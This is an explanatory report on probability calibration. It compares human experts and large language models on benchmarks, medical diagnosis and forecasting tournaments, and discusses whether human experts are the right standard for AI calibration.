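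Random error can also make people look overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, as Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) explain in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. If two-answer questions are so hard that people are guessing, an error in reporting their confidence can only raise it above 50%, and if the questions are so easy that people are certain, an error can only lower it below 100%.

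Luck in the score adds to this. Suppose someone has a 75% chance of being right on every question and says so each time. If she happens to get 70% right on one test, the test looks hard and she looks overconfident by 5 points. If she gets 80% right on another, it looks easy and she looks underconfident by 5 points. This happens because the same score is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence.

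Merkle proves in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that the hard-easy effect is nearly unavoidable. It must appear whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than the share of right answers does. In a model where all the tests draw on the same pool of questions, even someone who is perfectly calibrated on each question will almost always meet that condition. In a typical case, the effect would disappear only if the random error in people's reported confidence were about 40 percentage points, but estimates from real experiments put it between 12 and 17. People who pay no attention to the questions show the effect too, so finding it reveals almost nothing about how someone thinks.

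In 17 sets of general knowledge questions from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence rose by about 6 points for every 10-point fall in the share of right answers. After they corrected for luck and for the ends of the confidence scale, it rose by 2 points, which could have been chance. They advise caution about the exact figure because each correction relies on its own assumptions.

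Their argument suggests that random error can't explain overconfidence on questions people mostly get right, because these statistical effects should make people look underconfident when their accuracy is above 75%. The French doctors who judged headaches were right more than 75% of the time but were still overconfident by nine points. This is better evidence of real overconfidence than the American internists' far larger gap on hard cases, but it isn't conclusive because the headache cases were not a random sample of patients.

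Harvey (1997) objects that researchers who explain overconfidence as random error use "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection has some force. A patient who hears 80% from the imaginary expert has a 73% chance of a right diagnosis, whatever causes the gap. But the cause affects the remedy. Telling this expert to be less confident would correct her reports of 80% but make her reports of 60% worse. She would do better to judge each case several times and average the results, or to let someone recalibrate her reports by moving them all toward 70%.

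### Trick questions

Someone who relies on a good rule will look overconfident on a quiz full of exceptions to it. For example, Rome is slightly farther north than New York, but most people infer that it is farther south because they know it is warmer. It is reasonable to be fairly confident in that inference, since warmer cities are usually nearer the equator, but people who write quizzes like to ask about the exceptions.

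Juslin and colleagues tested this idea by comparing 95 sets of questions that researchers had chosen with 35 sets drawn at random, for example by picking pairs from a list of all the world's countries. People's average confidence was 73% in both. They got 64% of the chosen questions right and 72% of the random ones, so they were overconfident by 9 points on the chosen questions and by 1 point on the random ones.

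Critics had argued that random questions produce less overconfidence only because they are easier. To check, Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets of chosen and random questions with the same share of right answers, averaging 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points for the chosen questions and 5 for the random ones, so difficulty accounts for only part of the difference. The data came from separate studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

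The participants were not experts on the subjects of the questions, but researchers also choose the questions when they test experts, as they did with the written cases for doctors and Friedman's statements for NATO officials. The volunteers' good calibration in the geopolitical tournament is more impressive because the sponsor left out questions with obvious answers.

Selection does not explain some of the worst results. The clinic doctors who greatly overestimated the chance of pneumonia were judging their own patients. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters predict standard figures such as inflation, in surprising and unsurprising years alike.

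### Incentives and narrow ranges

Experts may know the right probability but have a reason to state a different one. For example, a doctor may fear missing a dangerous disease, and an intelligence analyst may fear being blamed.

Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts in an experiment where the analysts had little reason to fear blame. The analysts were underconfident on true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger, although Kelly and Mandel had expected them to be overconfident. Fear of blame may still affect the analysts' reports at work, but it can't be the only reason for their caution.

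Paying people to be accurate should help if they are poorly calibrated because they are careless or want to look good. It made no difference in the four Warsaw bridge tournaments, but the incentive was small. In two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players could each win up to 200 złoty (about €46), depending on their Brier scores. In the other two, three players each won a fixed 100 złoty. With about 40 forecasters in each tournament, a perfect score was worth less than €4 on average, and an ordinary improvement was worth far less. Wanting a contract to succeed or fail didn't distort the players' forecasts much either, since those trying to defeat a contract gave it about the same chance of success as those trying to make it.

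A different incentive, to be informative, may explain why people do so badly when they give ranges. Suppose one estate agent says that a house will sell for between $480,000 and $520,000, and another says between $200,000 and $800,000. It sells for $525,000. Only the second agent's range included the price, but most people would rather have heard from the first. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) use a similar example to show that people want ranges to be informative as well as correct.

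Some researchers defend narrow ranges as sensible. In everyday conversation, an answer has to be useful as well as true. Widening a range makes it more likely to be true but less useful, so a sensible speaker stops widening it well before they are nearly certain. Someone who says "I'll be there around half past five" is more helpful than someone who says "between five and eight". People are rarely asked for a 90% range, so when a researcher asks for one, they give the kind of range they would normally give. On this view, if far fewer than 90% of the ranges contain the true value, that is because people answered a different question, not because they misjudged what they know.

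McKenzie and colleagues tested how expertise affects people's estimates by giving 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was the expert on one subject and the novice on the other. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. When the answers were percentages, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but the ranges were also narrower, so they missed the true value about as often as the novices' did.

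When the answers were quantities, such as a company's revenue, the experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their ranges were no narrower than the novices' and contained the true answer somewhat more often (43% against 36%). McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students couldn't make their ranges wide enough for figures in the billions.

Other evidence supports the idea that people don't fully believe their own ranges. When researchers later ask people how many of their ranges contain the true value, the answer usually falls between the stated confidence level and the actual share. The psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman also found that people's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave the whole range at once, and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper limits in answer to separate questions. Moving a single limit closer to the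 middle doesn't make it more informative, so people are less tempted to do it. But 57% is still far below 80%, so a wish to be informative probably explains only part of why people's ranges are too narrow.

Random error may explain much of the rest. Random error in a stated probability is as likely to make someone underconfident as overconfident, but misplacing a range in either direction lowers its coverage. If the possible values follow a bell curve, moving a correct 90% range by one standard deviation reduces its coverage to 74%. According to Juslin and colleagues, random error accounts for most of the difference between ranges and other kinds of answers. A smaller part comes from people starting with a best guess and not moving far enough from it.

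Even if narrow ranges are sensible for the speaker, they can mislead the listener. McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked how often the 90% ranges would contain the true value. The students expected novices' ranges to contain it 48% of the time, which was nearly right. They expected 75% for experts, which was below the stated 90% but far above the 44% that experts had achieved.

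Such mistakes can be expensive. McKenzie and colleagues cite an American manufacturer that planned a new factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet demand. The marketing staff may have given the most helpful answer they could, but whoever chose the factory's size needed to know how high demand might go.

Experts' wish to be informative also makes it harder for them to learn from feedback. A listener can see at once that a range is narrow, but has to compare many ranges with their outcomes to find out how often the ranges contain the true value. Experts may therefore get credit for precision long before anyone notices that their ranges miss the true value too often.

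### What a "human level" describes

Kelly and Mandel's analysts also gave 90% ranges for the populations of cities, before and after a commercial calibration course. Over the two tests, their ranges contained the true figure about 56% of the time. On the true-or-false questions, their confidence was 12 points below their accuracy. The same people were therefore badly overconfident or clearly underconfident about the same subject, depending on the form of the answer.

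The course took three to four hours and included repeated tests with scores. It taught people to start with very wide ranges and to think of reasons they might be wrong. Afterwards the analysts' ranges were much better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. If Kelly and Mandel had tested only ranges, the course would have looked like a great success. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. The study had no untrained group for comparison, but the simplest interpretation is that the course made people less confident in general.

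The "human level" of calibration depends on the task, the setting and how the question is asked, so a profession has no single level. Doctors, for example, were mostly well calibrated about heart attacks but very badly calibrated about pneumonia. To find out how well its own doctors estimate the risk of pneumonia, a hospital would have to collect their estimates for its own patients, in the form it plans to use.

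## AI systems and people compared on the same questions

A hospital that wants to know whether an AI system is better calibrated than its doctors would need to have both answer the same questions and state their confidence. Few studies have done this. Many comparisons of AI with people did not record the people's confidence, or reported only a score that mixes calibration with accuracy. Most of these comparisons test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers usually ask these models for their confidence as a number, as they would ask a person.

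### Two hundred questions and one volunteer

In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one human volunteer. Each question had four options, and respondents gave an answer and the probability that it was right. Some questions needed exact arithmetic, some asked where a marble would end up if someone turned over a mug with a hole in it, and others asked for a particular word from a famous book. Fifty asked for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day.

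The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each had a Brier score of 0.103. The volunteer scored 0.105. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875 on average, and five models did worse.

These scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, because their uncertainty term depends on how often each participant is right. The fourth column of the table gives this term, which is the score each participant would have received by giving their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question.

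| | Right | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

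The volunteer got fewer answers right than either of the best models, but was better at telling which answers were right. Varying the stated confidence from question to question cut the volunteer's score by about half, from 0.208 to 0.105, compared with cuts of 43% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini tied for first place mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

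The comparison with guessing is also misleading. A model that is right 69.4% of the time and always gives 69.4% as its confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, but it scores 0.212, worse than the honest guesser. The guesser scores better because it is easier to predict that a random guess will be wrong than whether a fairly good answer will be right. Of the five models that did worse than guessing, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by always giving its own accuracy as its confidence. It was newer than Google's 2.5 models, which all did better, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

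One volunteer is a weak baseline for people in general. If the volunteer had missed one more question at 90% confidence instead of getting it right, the total penalty would have risen by 0.8, which is twice the gap between the volunteer and the best models over all 200 questions. Another volunteer could easily have done much better or worse. This one could use the internet but had only a minute per question, which is not how experts work. There is also an error somewhere in the volunteer's results, because the accuracy figures for the four kinds of question average 66%, not 70.5%. (Lower accuracy would make the volunteer's judgment of which answers were right look even better.)

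The volunteer also had the lowest ECE, but this lead deserves little weight because GPT-5 Standard's ECE was only 0.014 higher and typically varied by 0.010 between runs.

### Predicting age at death

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for familiar human errors. They tested no people, but they used measures that psychologists apply to people, and one of them, the psychologist Don Moore, had also analysed the geopolitical tournament.

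Across all the tests, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The French doctors who judged headaches had almost the same figures. The similarity is a coincidence, because the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on which questions are asked, for both models and people. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right. Most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier for them. Michael and colleagues left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", so the results exclude some of the clearest expressions of doubt.

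This looks like the hard-easy effect, but luck and random error can produce that effect in anyone. Michael and colleagues therefore designed a test, LifeEval, in which the true probabilities are known and luck doesn't affect the score. The test gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model then guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

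Suppose the person is an 80-year-old man and the model guesses 88, give or take 5 years. The guess is right if he dies at any age from 83 to 93. The US Social Security Administration publishes the chance that a man of each age will die within the year. To die at 83, he must survive the years when he is 80, 81 and 82 and then die in the next one, so multiplying those four chances gives the probability of death at 83. Doing the same for every age up to 93 and adding the results gives the true probability that the guess is right:

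P(guess is right) = sum over each age in the range of P(survives to that age) × P(dies at that age)

The researchers can compare a model's confidence with this probability without waiting to see when anyone dies. They can also make the task harder by narrowing the range. When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the true probability was 92.0%. So the models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one, though only the range differed.

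The average combines two kinds of model with very different calibration. Five were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Both kinds guessed ages about equally well. The true probability that a guess was right averaged 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models, close to the maximum possible of 56.8%. But the reasoning models were 53.5% confident, very close to their true probability, while the chat models were 66.5% confident. The ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

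The chat models were worse calibrated mainly because their confidence fell too little as questions got harder. For every 10-point drop in a question's best achievable probability, overconfidence rose by about 7 points among the chat models and less than 2 among the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by the full 10 points, so the model was about as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Random error could explain some of the overconfidence on the hardest questions, but it could explain the large gap between the two kinds of model only if the chat models' errors were far larger.

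LifeEval is a narrow test, and the models may have seen the government's tables during training. If so, they should have become more accurate as well as more confident, and this wouldn't justify failing to account for the width of the range. Nobody has reported how people do on LifeEval, so the results show that some models share a human error, but not whether they make it more or less than people do.

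Moore has also given people and models the same task. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's listing for *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, both guessed how other people had answered a survey, as in the television quiz *Family Feud*, and then estimated their own and others' scores. This design can separate overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, which confidence ratings on individual questions can't. The listing doesn't give the result, which the platform invited people to predict until 30 November 2026.

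Both studies tested models that AI companies have since replaced. The newest in *Confidence Bench* were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Neither study tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so their results don't establish how well calibrated the best models of late 2026 are.

### Medical cases

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same scenarios that 553 American practitioners had answered in Morgan's survey. They ran each scenario 100 times in October 2023 because the model's answers varied between runs. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but this is an unusually well-matched comparison between a model and a large group of clinicians.

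| Scenario | Supported by evidence | Practitioners' median | GPT-4's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive result | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Heart disease, before the test | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| Heart disease, after a positive result | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
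| Urinary infection, before the test | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive result | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| 1-in-1,000 puzzle, after a positive result | 2% | 95% | 2% |

GPT-4 solved the puzzle and came much closer than the practitioners on breast cancer. It was just as wrong as they were about a positive chest X-ray and worse about the urinary infection. That scenario mentioned an infection, but the patient had only bacteria in his urine, without symptoms. Some of the practitioners noticed this, but GPT-4 apparently based its estimates on the infection being real.

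On heart disease, GPT-4 overreacted to a positive stress test even more than the practitioners did. A positive result should multiply the odds of disease by 2 to 2.7, which would have raised GPT-4's estimate from 3% to 8% at most. Instead, its estimate rose to 69%, which multiplies the odds by about 70. The practitioners went from 10% to 70%, which multiplies them by about 21. GPT-4's starting estimate was already within the range that the evidence supports, so more accurate information about how common heart disease is would not have fixed this error.

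Rodman and colleagues report that GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the practitioners in every scenario, both before the test and after a negative result. In some cases this was because its answers were more consistent, not because its typical answer was better. Before the test for a urinary infection, its median estimate (26%) was further from the truth than the practitioners' (20%), but its average error was 26 points and theirs was 32, because some practitioners gave very high estimates. A hundred runs of one model also aren't equivalent to a hundred doctors, because the model may repeat the same mistake in nearly every run, while different doctors may make different mistakes. The survey of practitioners appeared in a medical journal in 2021, so GPT-4 may have seen the cases in training.

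In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (September 2026), Dolphin and Knowles gave real patients' photographs of skin conditions to three newer models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Three dermatologists had already diagnosed each case and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the models rated theirs on the same scale.

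On 78 of the cases, the researchers compared each dermatologist, and each model, with the other two dermatologists. The best model, Gemini, gave those two dermatologists' leading diagnosis as its first choice 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for individual dermatologists. On a looser test, which counted a match between any of the listed diagnoses, the dermatologists were ahead by 74.4% to 68.4%.

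The models' confidence was much less useful. On a larger set of 318 cases, their confidence in their first diagnosis averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 and hardly changed from case to case. It also had almost no relation to the dermatologists' confidence, with correlations of 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A clinic that sent only the model's low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss many of the cases dermatologists find difficult.

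Across all the diagnoses the models listed, the dermatologists agreed more with those given higher confidence. Much of this probably reflects the order of the list, since the models gave lower ratings to their second and third choices. The ratings reflected that a first diagnosis was more likely than a third, but not that one patient was harder to diagnose than another.

Dolphin and Knowles call the models overconfident because diagnoses rated 5 out of 5 for confidence matched at least one dermatologist's only 67% of the time for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence, because a rating of 5 need not mean 100%, and nobody confirmed the diagnoses with a biopsy or other test, so a model could be right when all three dermatologists were wrong. The researchers also didn't check the dermatologists' own confidence against their colleagues' diagnoses in the same way, and they tested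 cheaper models rather than the companies' best. But none of these limitations explains why the models' confidence barely varied.

In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four models the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. The models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Google's Gemma-3-27B would have ranked about 1,628th in 2023, high enough to choose from 43 of the 45 specialties.

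The exam's scoring tests whether candidates know when they are likely to be wrong. A right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. Answering with probability *p* of being right earns an average of 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 points, so leaving a blank is better only when *p* is below 25%. Even the models' least confident answers were right more often than that, so they could never gain by leaving blanks. This may reflect the low threshold more than the models' self-knowledge, and the exam doesn't record how confident the human candidates were.

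The researchers also compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version that Google had trained further on medical material. MedGemma was less overconfident but also less accurate. The medical training had lowered its confidence without making that confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, much as feedback had done for the Dutch residents who diagnosed hard cases.

### Forecasting tournaments

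The strongest evidence of AI matching top human experts comes from forecasting, though the published scores mainly measure accuracy. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. It compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

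An early update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

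However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the newest models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute therefore adjusts everyone's Brier score for the estimated difficulty of the questions they answered. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

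Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. This objection is serious because teamwork made forecasters more accurate in the Good Judgment Project's randomized trial. The company also argues that models may be copying the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. A model that copies a well-calibrated market will also look well calibrated, but it may be of little use on questions that have no market.

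*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, supports this concern. By 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market prices they were shown. The superforecasters hadn't either, though they and one of Cassi's systems came closest. If failing to beat the market counts against the AI, it should also count against the people.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok, which searched for information and forecast all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. The four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

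Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a stricter comparison. Human professionals and AI bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and the bots do not see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals have three days and can read and discuss one another's forecasts, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals competed against a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions.

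Metaculus scores each yes-or-no question by dividing the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by 100. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots averaged −1.25, roughly what they would score if they gave the actual outcome 59.3% whenever the professionals gave it 60%. A year earlier they averaged −20.03, equivalent to 49% against 60%.

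By summer 2026 the difference had almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26, far too small to distinguish from a tie. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. An AI team made up of all 274 bots did much worse, averaging −12.08, so these results describe only the best AI forecasters.

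Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition between people and AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer cup on 20 August 2026 and that AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that enters bots. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander concludes that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized ones.

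These results don't show that the bots are as well calibrated as the people, because neither the July ForecastBench announcement nor Metaculus's spring report gives calibration separately from accuracy. In the spring results, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This suggests that the two teams' probabilities differed. The professionals may have given more extreme probabilities, which usually improved their scores but hurt them badly when they were wrong. That wouldn't establish which team was better calibrated, because extreme probabilities can be justified.

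Two forecasters can get the same Brier score on the same events with very different calibration. Suppose half of the events happen, so the uncertainty term is 0.25. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with a resolution of 0.15 scores 0 − 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.10. Another forecaster separates the events better, with a resolution of 0.16, but states probabilities that are typically about 10 points off. This adds a miscalibration term of 0.01, so the score is 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.10. The first forecaster is the better choice for someone who has to act on the probabilities as stated, but someone with enough past forecasts to correct the second forecaster's probabilities could lower that score to about 0.09 and should prefer the second.

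## Setting the standard by human experts

One way to set a standard is to require an AI system to be as well calibrated as the human experts whose judgments it replaces or supports. The argument for this human-relative standard is short:

1. Without the AI, a human expert would make the judgment.
2. A tool is acceptable if it leaves people no worse off.
3. So an AI that is as well calibrated as the expert is calibrated well enough.

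Requiring AI to be as well calibrated as human experts seems fair, because it would be odd to reject an AI for poor calibration while relying on a doctor who is no better. It also avoids having to decide how much error is acceptable, since the experts' own error becomes the limit. But that limit depends heavily on which experts are tested and how, and an AI and a doctor with the same calibration error can still have very different effects on patients.

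### What people would get without the AI

Some people who consult an AI have no expert to turn to. Someone who lives hours from the nearest clinic may otherwise have to guess what her cough means. An AI that is worse calibrated than a doctor could still help her if it is better calibrated than her own guess. But it could also harm her if it tells her with unjustified 95% confidence that the cough is harmless, and she therefore skips a trip to the clinic that she would otherwise have made.

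Other people would get something better than a single expert, such as a team or a doctor who also uses AI. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested intermediate and senior doctors on 40 cases, with and without help from a language model. It counted a case as solved by a group if more than half of the group's diagnoses were right. The intermediate doctors solved 16 cases without AI and 27 with it, and the senior doctors solved 23 without it and 33 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36 by itself.

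Imagine another AI that solves 25 of these cases. It beats senior doctors working alone but loses to less experienced doctors who have AI help. Once most doctors use AI, the unaided doctor is no longer what patients would otherwise get, and the bar rises every time doctors adopt a better model. (These figures count correct diagnoses and don't measure calibration, but the same problem would arise with calibration.)

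Researchers disagree about whether people should be allowed to use AI when they are compared with AI systems. Either choice is reasonable, but the two produce different measures of human performance. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts at designing AI experiments, barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) allowed its 424 participants to use AI tools to search for information, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

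### Which expert counts

Even if the alternative is one unaided expert, somebody has to decide which expert to compare the AI with. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) considers the best clinician, the worst, the average and whoever is reasonably available, and settles on the "best, reasonably available human". Comparing the AI with the very best doctor would be unrealistic, because she needs time off and can't make every decision. But some of the available doctors may not be very good, and beating them would prove little.

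Whether an AI meets the standard can depend on which physicians it is compared with. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies of generative AI, mostly of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models got 52.1% of diagnoses right. In the 17 studies that also tested physicians, non-experts were only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the models, while experts were 15.8 points more accurate. Those models are now old, and Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the 83 studies at high risk of bias, so the result illustrates the problem better than it describes current AI.

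In Metaculus's spring 2026 forecasting tournament, the best bots as a team almost tied with the team of professionals, but nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The top bot would therefore meet a standard set by the least successful professional, but not one set by a typical professional. Metaculus cautions that luck affects individual rankings more than the comparison between teams.

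A standard based on superforecasters also depends on how they work. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, about eight superforecasters answered each ForecastBench question, while even a basic order from the company involves 16 or more, who can update their forecasts and have others challenge them. A team like that is the right comparison for a government department that would otherwise buy the company's forecasts, but not for a newspaper reader who would otherwise rely on a hunch.

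Experts who answer in a hurry set a low standard for AI to meet. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) re-examines a well-known study in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions to be good or very good, but only 22% of physicians' answers. The physicians had been replying to strangers on Reddit, and their answers averaged 52 words, compared with ChatGPT's 211. One physician's advice about possible cancer was to stop googling. Collins notes that researchers test AI against people as they actually perform, while debates about replacing doctors tend to assume an ideal doctor.

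A standard set by experts can also be higher than it seems. *TasteVal* paid at least two experts per task to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject, then had each of them attempt the task and used the best attempt as its standard. If two experts and an AI are all equally good, the AI will beat both experts only a third of the time, so an AI that usually fails such a test may still be as good as a typical expert.

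Setting a standard for calibration is also difficult because the most senior experts aren't always the best calibrated, as the lawyers' results showed. A hospital that wants a demanding standard therefore has to measure its doctors' calibration before choosing among them, instead of just picking the most senior.

### Equal on average

Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 1,000 patients, state 80% confidence every time, and are right 750 times. Both are overconfident by 5 points overall. The doctor is right 75% of the time for every kind of patient. The AI is right for 720 of the 900 patients who belong to a majority group, but for only 30 of the 100 who belong to a minority, so its stated confidence is correct for the majority and 50 points too high for the minority.

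Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, warns that overall gains from medical AI can mask systematic harm to minority groups. AI and doctors make different mistakes. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Dermatological Diagnosis*, the models got some cases wrong that specialists got right, and vice versa. Of the 40 cases in the study of rare diseases, Claude solved 13 that neither group of unaided doctors solved. Replacing doctors with an equally good AI will therefore help some patients and harm others.

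Whether this matters depends on what "no worse off" means. The AI in the example passes if patients must be no worse off on average, but fails if no individual patient may be worse off. Nearly any change to a hospital would fail that stricter test, even hiring a better doctor who makes mistakes with different patients. A more workable rule is that no recognizable group of patients should be worse off. Applying it requires enough cases to measure calibration separately for each group, and these are hardest to get for the small groups that most need the protection.

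Experts who rely on the same AI can also make the same errors. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors misjudges one case in ten, independently of the others. A patient who sees two of them has a 1 in 100 chance that both are wrong. If all 1,000 doctors instead rely on one AI that also misjudges one case in ten, the average number of errors is the same, but a second doctor gives the same answer as the first, so the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10. If the AI misjudges a certain type of case, all 1,000 doctors may be wrong at once.

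Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued formally in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can make society worse off because its failures are correlated, even if the rule looks best to each user. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) extends the concern to probability forecasts.

Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that the usual objections to monoculture fail and that the better ones aren't decisive. In particular, they doubt that it makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere.

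It is also hard to tell how much agreement is too much, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. But suppose both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each independently gets 60% of the hard half right. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but they now agree on all the easy questions and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% of the total, and the extra agreement comes entirely from the variation in difficulty.

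Doctors' errors are not independent either. The typical practitioner in Morgan's survey overestimated the probability of every disease, so a second practitioner would often have repeated the first one's mistake. The 1 in 100 figure therefore makes human second opinions look more reliable than they are. A useful comparison would measure how often doctors repeat one another's errors and how often an AI repeats its own, which a calibration score doesn't show.

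There is some reason to keep both human experts and AI if they make different kinds of errors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, report that groups combining people and AI did best at diagnosing written cases. If they are right, a hospital that replaces its doctors with an equally well-calibrated AI gives up the chance to combine the two.

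### Conditions for a fair comparison

An AI's calibration on exam questions can't be compared with a doctor's calibration on headache patients, because whoever gets the easier questions tends to look less overconfident. An AI could also look better or worse than the Canadian intelligence analysts depending on whether the tester asked for ranges or for true-or-false answers.

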